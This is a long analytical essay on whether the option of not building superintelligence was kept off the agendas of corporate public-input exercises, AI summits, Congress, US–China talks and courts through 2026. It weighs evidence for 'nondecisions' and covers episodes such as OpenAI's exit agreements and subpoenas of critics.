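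The training method required instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X." An instruction not to build the AI can't take that form, because a model must already exist to choose between responses.

The Collective Intelligence Project also removed statements that it judged irrelevant or technically infeasible, along with nonsense and duplicates. One removed statement was that AI should be restricted from people with a criminal record. A statement that nobody should build superintelligence would presumably have been removed too. The organisers published the data from before and after their filtering, which makes it easier to check whether anyone submitted one. If nobody did, the exercise fails the first condition for a nondecision, because there was no demand to stop.

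Even if the moderators had let such a statement through, it would have had difficulty reaching the constitution. The organisers sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the probability of agreement in one group by the probability of agreement in the other. The effective cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent agreement in each group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the groups contain 55 and 45 per cent of participants. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller support a statement against building superintelligence, about 57 per cent of all participants agree with it, but it scores roughly 0.1.

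The organisers chose this rule to protect smaller groups from the tyranny of the majority, which is a respectable aim. It works for finding principles that almost no one objects to, but it would be a poor way to decide a question on which the public is split.

Huang and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed public input into organisational or governance decisions, and that their work could do harm by distracting from the importance of such input.

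In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI described the programme more ambitiously, as a step towards democratic processes for overseeing AGI and, ultimately, superintelligence.

The eight suggested questions were much narrower. They included when an assistant should give medical advice, how it should discuss public figures, and whom an image generator should depict when a user asks for "a CEO". Teams could write their own questions, but the grants covered only model behaviour. OpenAI also encouraged questions that a simple yes or no could not answer adequately. That is sensible advice for a team studying deliberation, but it also discourages asking whether anyone should build superintelligence.

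OpenAI's grant program drew nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported the teams' lessons, one of which concerns who gets to vote as well as what they vote on. Some teams found that the participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how AI models behaved. OpenAI announced a new team to collect public input and build it into its systems, but again only on model behaviour.

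*Recursive Public*, a report by one of the teams funded through OpenAI's grant programme, calls it vital to include diverse audiences in setting the agenda and says that future deliberations need a clear connection to outcomes that matter to the participants. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* in August 2026 that the programme had never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

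In October 2023, Meta held the largest of the company forums, where 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing what principles should guide how AI chatbots engage with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes an agenda of 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Participants considered whether chatbots should disclose that they are bots, how humanlike they should be, and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. None of the proposals let participants reject the chatbots themselves.

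The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain. Opinions can evidently change during a discussion, which the voting models above don't allow for. If participants had spent a weekend discussing whether to build far more powerful AI, their opinions might have moved in either direction.

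Meta's later forums covered similar topics. In October 2024, according to Meta, 887 people in five countries discussed how AI agents should interact with users. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them.

Meta also publishes its criteria for choosing a topic, which should be significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. Whether to build superintelligence seems to meet all three easily. But Meta says it uses the forums to inform its products and policies, and that purpose probably explains why the topics are narrower.

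Anthropic later came closer to asking whether to build advanced AI, though in an opinion poll rather than a deliberation. It surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 27 per cent put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways to make sure AI serves humanity (Anthropic, 2026). An AI company can evidently ask the public about the pace of its own industry, although slowing development still means building AI.

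### Forums outside the companies

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. The request presupposed that the United States would sustain and enhance its dominance in AI, but people could write what they liked, and they submitted more than 10,000 comments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, asked for a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control. People could therefore propose not building some kinds of advanced AI, but nobody had to weigh that option against the alternatives in public before the government released the resulting plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

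Public comments also come from people and organisations with the time and motive to write, so nobody can tell from 10,000 comments how the public ranks the options. Organisers of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies try to do better by recruiting a group closer to a cross-section of the public and giving its members time to learn and argue.

Their agendas have mostly been narrower, though. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which had helped run Meta's forums, convened 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that they discussed proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI. At a one-day event in Edinburgh in spring 2026, 99 officials, academics, professionals and members of the public produced recommendations on skills,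 infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, according to the University of Edinburgh.

In a more revealing case from French-speaking Switzerland, the participants chose the issues themselves. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people, drawn by weighted lot from volunteers, met for four days in November 2025. They heard from experts and politicians, identified eight clusters of issues and reduced them to five, mostly by merging. They wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None concerned whether anyone should build superintelligence, and two called for more support for AI research.

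Nobody had left N off the menu for these volunteers, and they had apparently thought about the dangers of AI. Their preamble says that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and calls for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously. In the survey from which the organisers drew the volunteers, 63 per cent of 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Critics who assume that ordinary people will ask whether to build advanced AI once they can set the agenda have to explain why this group's final proposals don't mention that question.

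There are several possible explanations. The assembly set aside one issue, which the report doesn't identify. The participants may also have thought that a small country has little say over what American and Chinese companies build. The host, the AI Center of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, supplied the main expert, and one of the proposals lists the institute among the possible recipients of research funding. But an organiser can benefit from a recommendation without having arranged it, and participants in an exit survey rated the host's neutrality at an average of 9.8 out of 11. The simplest interpretation is that other matters seemed more urgent or more within the participants' reach.

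A small inquiry run by Project Save the World, a Canadian group concerned with global dangers, did consider whether to build advanced AI. Its members met weekly for five weeks from late October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that they had volunteered, so they were not a representative sample of the public. According to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, development would ideally pause until designers could build in certain changes, such as making AI systems defer to human preferences. The same sentence includes practical and economic objections to a pause. The inquiry shows that a group of citizens can discuss a "not until" option without special arrangements, and that people may back away from an option they call ideal because they don't expect it to happen.

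Some writers want assemblies to address the question directly. In the August essay, Landemore proposes asking people all over the world what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", and what it should never be allowed to do. The words "if anything" allow the answer "nothing". To save time, the consultation would begin on AI companies' own platforms, and their models would turn the answers into a draft. Landemore recognises that a few companies would still control those models, and wants later assemblies to be able to amend or replace the draft. Without this safeguard, the companies would be making something close to Romer and Rosenthal's final offer.

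A month later, Landemore (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments could slow AI development.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies of randomly chosen citizens are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear in pursuing it, but bad at working out what caused a technical incident. Option N needs both kinds of judgement. An assembly could decide how strong the evidence that a future machine would be safe must be before anyone went ahead, and specialists could determine whether the evidence was that strong.

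### Must a company ask whether its product should exist?

The companies have a good reply to the complaint that they left out N. A company that consults people on how its product behaves has no obligation to ask them whether the product should exist. A brewery that asks its customers about a new label isn't concealing a debate about prohibition. People who want prohibition can take it to their legislature, which can impose it on everyone, while the brewery can't. A thousand Americans recruited by a survey firm also have no authority to decide for the world whether superintelligence should exist. A company that pretended to let them decide would deserve more criticism than one that asked them about chatbots.

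OpenAI came close to making this reply in its 2023 announcement. It restricted the grants to model behaviour because it could test recommendations by comparing models that followed them with models that didn't. It acknowledged that democratic processes could address many other issues, such as how AI's benefits are distributed, and described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. A decision about whether to build superintelligence can't be tested in the same way, because users can't be split between a world that has it and a world that doesn't.

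The reply works well for Anthropic's exercise, because Anthropic promised rules for a chatbot and delivered them. It works less well for OpenAI's grants, because OpenAI had said that the governance of the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, and had mentioned superintelligence by name. A participant who took that seriously might reasonably have expected questions about more than medical advice and pictures of CEOs. OpenAI could also have asked whether it should itself try to build superintelligence, which was a decision within its own authority.

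Still, a narrow scope alone is not a nondecision. The rules of these consultations excluded the question of whether to build advanced AI, and a "no" would have threatened the companies that wrote the rules. But there is no record of a participant trying to raise the question and being turned away, so the evidence does not establish a nondecision.

The brewery comparison is also limited because superintelligence would affect people who never use it, whereas people who don't drink can ignore a brewery's label. That is a reason for somebody to ask the public, though not necessarily for the companies to do so. The companies' reply leaves the asking to governments, so its strength depends on how likely people are to get a government to take up the question.

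## Where the question has been raised, and where it has not

The companies that consulted the public about chatbots could fairly reply that anyone who wants superintelligence banned should take the matter to a government. Many people have tried to do so since March 2023. How much progress they have made depends partly on whether press coverage counts, because a question can be widely covered without any institution having to answer it.

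### Three agendas

In *Participation in American Politics* (1972), the political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder distinguished the issues a public discusses from those its institutions have taken up. An issue reaches the public agenda when many people know of it, want something done, and think some government has the authority to do it. It reaches the formal agenda when an institution is seriously considering it. John Kingdon, another political scientist, made a finer distinction in a 1984 book based on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. Officials pay attention to many subjects at once but are about to decide only a few, and Kingdon called those few the decision agenda.

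Kingdon also distinguished a subject on the agenda from the alternatives that officials consider for it. AI has been on the formal agenda of most large governments since 2023, so counting summits and hearings reveals little. The important question is whether the alternatives ever included not building superintelligence.

An issue can also be on the formal agenda only for show. Cobb and Elder described a "pseudo-agenda", on which legislators register a demand without considering its merits. For instance, they may introduce a bill that nobody expects to advance, to placate its supporters.

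### From the pause letter to New Delhi

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The pause concerned the timing of development, but the signatories also asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said that unelected tech leaders should not make that decision.

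The people who received the letter's request considered it and turned it down, which was a decision rather than a nondecision, and Dahl would have recorded a defeat for the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, and OpenAI carried on. Several members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied that they shared the letter's core message, though not its more alarmist statements, and asked for a world summit. At a Senate hearing in May, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spoke against a flat halt, arguing that rivals abroad would not stop.

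The summit took place that November at Bletchley Park in England. Its published programme listed roundtables on misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society, followed by sessions on what developers, governments and scientists should do. The developers' session was about how to "scale responsibly", which presupposes scaling. Still, the roundtable on loss of control was a very good opening to ask whether anyone should build such systems, and Bengio, Russell and Musk all attended the summit.

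The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further in addressing whether to build advanced AI. Sixteen companies promised to define thresholds of severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. This promise puts a real condition on development, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

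The themes of the Paris summit in February 2025 were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The New Delhi summit a year later had seven themes, grouped under people, planet and progress, and one of them was safe and trusted AI.

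The summits meet some of the four conditions for a nondecision, but the evidence does not show that one occurred. The demand was public throughout, and a campaign group, PauseAI, organised protests in several countries before the Seoul meeting. The companies had a lot to lose. Seoul also provides a comparison, because that summit produced a conditional promise not to build. But nobody has identified an organiser who removed the question from a programme, or a rule that kept it off. Hosts choose themes for many reasons. France wanted investment and India wanted attention to poorer countries, and neither had to suppress the question to pursue its aim.

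In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former White House adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no end date. It was not addressed to anyone in particular, so no institution had to reply.

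Parliaments outside the United States have mostly discussed advanced AI without deciding anything about it. In July 2023 the British House of Lords debated a motion to take note of the development of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. Such motions allow a debate but don't commit the House to anything. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. One of them, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, wanted an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people knew how to contain it. The question has reached legislators, but it is a long way from a vote. To call the lack of a vote a nondecision, someone would have to identify a motion or amendment that a whip or a minister kept off the order paper.

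### The appeals of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies themselves began to call for restraint. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." An Anthropic researcher had resigned that month over what he considered reckless risks.

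These announcements were about when to build advanced AI, not whether to build it. They still matter to the question of whether, because once the builders had asked for restraint, it became harder to dismiss everyone who asked for more restraint as ignorant of the technology.

On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that tech executives were urging the UN to act. Around the same time, OpenAI issued a statement asking governments and the operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats and vulnerabilities. Such channels could help a great deal in an emergency, but they would not require anyone to slow down in building superintelligence.

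The UN can consider banning a technology. In March 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a declaration calling on member states to prohibit human cloning. The declaration was not binding and many countries ignored it, but the question of a ban did come to a vote.

The UN General Assembly created its newest forum for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025 and scheduled the first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The founding resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military matters and lists topics such as safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries with little AI capacity, human rights, and human oversight. A delegate could raise a ban on superintelligence as a safety issue, but the chairs would only summarise the discussion, so the Dialogue lacks what Kingdon calls a decision agenda. This limit applies to every proposal, so it is weak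 evidence that anyone wanted to keep a ban off the agenda. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a government asked to discuss a ban and an official prevented it.

### A bill in Congress

On the day of the Security Council briefing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the first of these proposals that would ban superintelligence under US law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

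The first definition sets a much lower bar than the one used here. A lawyer could argue that some frontier AI already matches people across a broad range of tasks. The difference could determine whether the law forbids a future machine or present products, but it is easy to miss because news reports described the ban as covering systems that exceed human ability. A second list in the bill, of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", also includes abilities that fall short of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

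The rest of the bill combines whether, when and how:

- **The ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. A new cabinet-level department would enforce the prohibition and supervise the destruction of any system that broke it.
- **The pause.** Development of advanced AI would stop until the department was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then submit plans in advance and need approval before public deployment.
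- **The penalties.** Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the corporate death penalty.
- **Other countries.** US policy would be to seek international agreements, and to use tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

The ban is an outright prohibition, while the pause is closer to a delay, because a willing government could end it by staffing an office and finishing the rules. A legislator could easily support one without the other.

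Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who backed the bill, the engineer in a personal capacity. Others worried about AI held back, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

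The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and no vote on it had been reported by early December. If it is still pending when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Is that a nondecision? There is a written demand, with criminal penalties attached, that plainly threatens the AI companies. Congress's earlier attempt to ban human cloning is a good comparison. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 for a ban with penalties of up to ten years in prison, but the Senate never passed it.

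The remaining condition is an act or rule that stopped the demand. A committee chair who lets a bill die could count, since the chair could have scheduled it and chose not to. But most bills in Congress die that way, and the sponsors unveiled this one less than six weeks before an election, so it's hard to tell suppression from lack of time. It would also matter whether the sponsors tried to bypass the committee with a petition, which House rules allow if a majority signs. If they reintroduce the bill in January, the committee will have two years to act on it, which will be a much fairer test.

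Cobb and Elder might call the bill a pseudo-agenda item. The sponsors must have known it was unlikely to pass. But Sanders had held a briefing for senators with outside experts the week before, which is more than a sponsor needs to do just to please supporters.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Congress could forbid American companies, but not Chinese ones, to build superintelligence. The talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are therefore the most important negotiations for anyone who thinks a ban would have to cover both countries. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna asked only for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

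When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to government talks on AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled the form of the talks during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. The two governments' accounts of the result are nearly the same, and both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The American account, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports in most detail, calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the next round will be in November.

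The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout and did not mention any such agreement. The new term makes the record harder to interpret, because an American official's report that the leaders discussed super intelligence could mean they discussed chatbots, drones, or machines that surpass humanity.

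On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the summit, described what the dialogue would cover. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

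Neither government reported any discussion of a ban on superintelligence, a joint pause, a ceiling on model capabilities, or the inspections needed to enforce one. Everything on the list concerns how to build and use AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts nonetheless considered the September steps important because they created working groups that might stop disputes from escalating. A group that meets regularly could also take up harder questions later.

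Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, seemed keen to prevent that. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There are three accounts of what they concluded about AI:

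- Bessent said that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
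- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has Xi calling for more coordination against AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain always under human control. It mentions no agreement on military AI and no guardrails.

The military pledge is the only specific result, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. The pledge limits only what armed forces may do with AI, so a country could build superintelligence and still honour it by keeping an officer in the loop. Bessent had expected an exchange on testing, but neither he nor Xinhua reported that one took place.

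Of all the venues, this one comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Sanders made the demand publicly and named the forum. Kratsios's remark looks like a rule about what the dialogue may become, and the administration that set it wants to keep America's lead, which a ban would threaten. There is also a comparison, because American and Chinese leaders do discuss restraints on dangerous technologies. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi reached agreements on nuclear risks with Russia's president in Shenzhen.

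But Kratsios wrote after the September summit, so his remark can't explain what the leaders left out. It also concerns global governance, and an agreement between two countries not to build something might not count as that. Most importantly, nobody has shown that either delegation wanted to discuss a ban. Xi spoke of developing AI under human control, which assumes it will be developed, and China complains that American chip controls hold its companies back. If both governments want to build, neither needs to keep the question off the agenda. Sanders made his request from outside the summit, and Trump decided not to raise it there. The verdict is therefore "not shown", though draft agendas from either side could change it.

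### The White House Accord

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump met technology executives in Washington and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight for frontier AI, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding", though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn them into regulation. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had until 31 December to form internal safety teams and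 hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their controls were due by the end of January.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, similarly describes an agreement on controls, audits and boards. None of these accounts mentions a limit on what the companies may develop or how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

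The Accord currently specifies only who will check the models. It could still delay or even prevent the launch of some systems if the standards due in January allow auditors to fail a model and if failure has consequences.

The comparison with Seoul is awkward for the signatories, because five of the six (all but Nvidia) were among the sixteen companies that promised there in 2024 not to develop a model at all if they couldn't make it safe enough. So these companies can discuss with governments, and sign, a promise not to build under certain conditions. Amodei had announced his slowdown only weeks before the Accord, and would presumably have been willing to talk about pace. The case therefore includes a demand, companies threatened by it, and a comparison.

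Here too, there is no evidence that anyone acted to keep the question off the agenda. Someone may have proposed a clause like Seoul's, and a company or an official may have had it removed, which would make this a clear nondecision. It is also possible that nobody proposed one, because the Seoul promise still stood and the White House wanted a short document about audits. An early draft of the Accord would probably show which happened.

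### A court and an election

Nonprofits have also raised the question in court, outside negotiations. Claims Journal reported in November that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on the 12th, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

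Unlike a petition or a bill, a lawsuit can't simply be ignored, but a judge can dispose of it without reaching the main question. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, and fear of a future catastrophe does not obviously qualify. If the case fails on that ground, a rule will have stopped the demand without anyone deciding it, and the second condition will be met. The third would not be met unless the companies had some part in keeping the requirement in place. California's voters adopted it to curb abusive lawsuits of all kinds, long before these companies had anything to fear from it, so any benefit to them would otherwise be luck.

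The November midterms came closer to changing who sets the agenda. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. But the candidates talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to a November analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. The AI policy publication Transformer judged the same month that AI had decided few races apart from some local ones and ballot measures. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters support or oppose building superintelligence.

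Kingdon's theory suggests that the result still matters, because a subject tends to reach the decision agenda when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics coincide. By late September there was a bill, and even the companies acknowledged the problem, but the politics were not favourable. Democratic committee chairs could now schedule hearings on a ban. Many may prefer something milder, as Khanna did, and then the question of whether to build would lose in the ordinary way, to other Democrats' priorities. Any bill that passed would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

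### Refusal or nondecision?

Trump has been open about his opposition to strong regulation of AI. At the UN in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. During Xi's visit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he also posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The newspaper took this as opposition to guardrails, which fits his other statements, though taken literally it would mean a freeze. According to BigGo Finance, even on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back.

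On new curbs from his own administration, this is an open refusal. People asked for them, he had the authority to act, and he publicly turned them down and gave a reason. He resembles the minister who considered prohibition for an afternoon and rejected it. Critics can attack the reason or ask how much the companies influenced him, but the second condition is not met. Calling his answer a nondecision would repeat the mistake Wolfinger complained about, of treating every defeat as proof of hidden power.

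Trump has rejected regulation of AI in general, but this answers the question of whether to build superintelligence only by implication. Someone can oppose regulating AI in general and still want nobody to build superintelligence. Trump may well think that superintelligence in the narrow sense should exist, and his talk of winning suggests that he does.

He also can't refuse on behalf of everyone else. Congress can vote on a ban that he dislikes, and a court can rule on one. But a president's public refusal can discourage people from asking. An official who would have put a ban on the agenda for Shenzhen might have concluded in September that there was no point, and a senator might not bother with a bill that faces a veto. Those would be anticipated reactions, which may be common and may rest on accurate predictions, but so far nobody has come forward to describe one.

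| Venue | Date | Was the question raised? | Was it decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter to AI companies and governments | March 2023 | Yes, mainly as a six-month pause | Companies carried on; no government imposed a moratorium |
| Bletchley, Paris and Delhi summits | November 2023 to February 2026 | Not in the published themes | No |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | In part, as a company promise about unsafe models | Each company decides for itself |
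| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Yes | No institution had to answer |
| British Parliament | 2023 to 2025 | Yes, by some members | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Created August 2025 | Not a listed topic | It can't decide |
| UN Security Council | September 2026 | Risks raised; no ban reported | No |
| US Congress | September 2026 | Yes, in the Sanders–Casar bill | No vote reported |
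| Trump–Xi talks | September and November 2026 | From outside; no sign of it at the table | No |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | No sign of it | No |
| The US president | September to November 2026 | Yes, as part of calls for new curbs | Yes, he refused strong new curbs |
| Midterm elections | November 2026 | Rarely | Not on the ballot as such |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | November 2026 | Yes, for the most advanced models | Pending |

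## How a challenge can be kept from decision: four methods tested on AI

In most of the venues where the question of whether to build advanced AI could have come up, there was no evidence that anyone acted to keep it out, such as by deleting an agenda item or warning off a delegate. In *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz describe four forms of nondecision-making to look for, from the most direct to the least. People can use force against those who make a demand, threaten or reward them, invoke an accepted norm or procedure against the demand, or change the norms, rules and symbols themselves so that later demands face a higher barrier.

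Such an act counts as a nondecision only if it meets the four conditions. Companies fire people, and presidents insult their critics, for many reasons.

### Force

Bachrach and Baratz were thinking of the beatings and murders of civil rights workers in the American South. There seems to be no known case of anyone using violence to stop someone from arguing against building superintelligence.

The closest example is the handful of arrests San Francisco police made when members of Stop AI, a protest group that wants a ban, blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Police would also arrest people for blocking a bank, and the protesters could still make their demand from the pavement. The prosecution also brought them publicity when, in November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a public talk and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify at their trial.

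### Sanctions and co-optation

The second form covers penalties and rewards. One reward is co-optation, which gives critics a place or a stake in an organisation so that they have less reason to oppose it.

OpenAI's former exit agreement looked very much like a sanction. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and had forbidden them to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around AGI, refused anyway, expecting to lose about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

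Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise the same month.

This case meets more of the conditions than most. OpenAI wrote the rule, which protected the company. An open letter about the dangers of advanced AI, published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offers a rough comparison, but it asked companies to let their staff raise concerns, not to stop building. Nobody has said that they would have argued against superintelligence in public if the contract had not prevented it. People who signed the contract are now mostly free to say so, so their silence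 is weak evidence that few of them had that argument to make.

A year later, while defending a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it. In October 2025, NBC News counted at least seven. They included the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a California law on safety disclosures by frontier AI developers. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages, including those to legislators about the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said the subpoena it received had made it practically impossible to buy insurance.

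Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. That is a fair question for a litigant, and lawyers often subpoena third parties, but it's less clear why OpenAI would need messages about SB 53 to answer it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

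Whatever the motive, the subpoenas are not known to have stopped anything. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October. Other small groups may have seen the subpoenas and decided to keep quiet, which would be an anticipated reaction, but only those groups could confirm it.

In the most recent and most disputed case, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was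 how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

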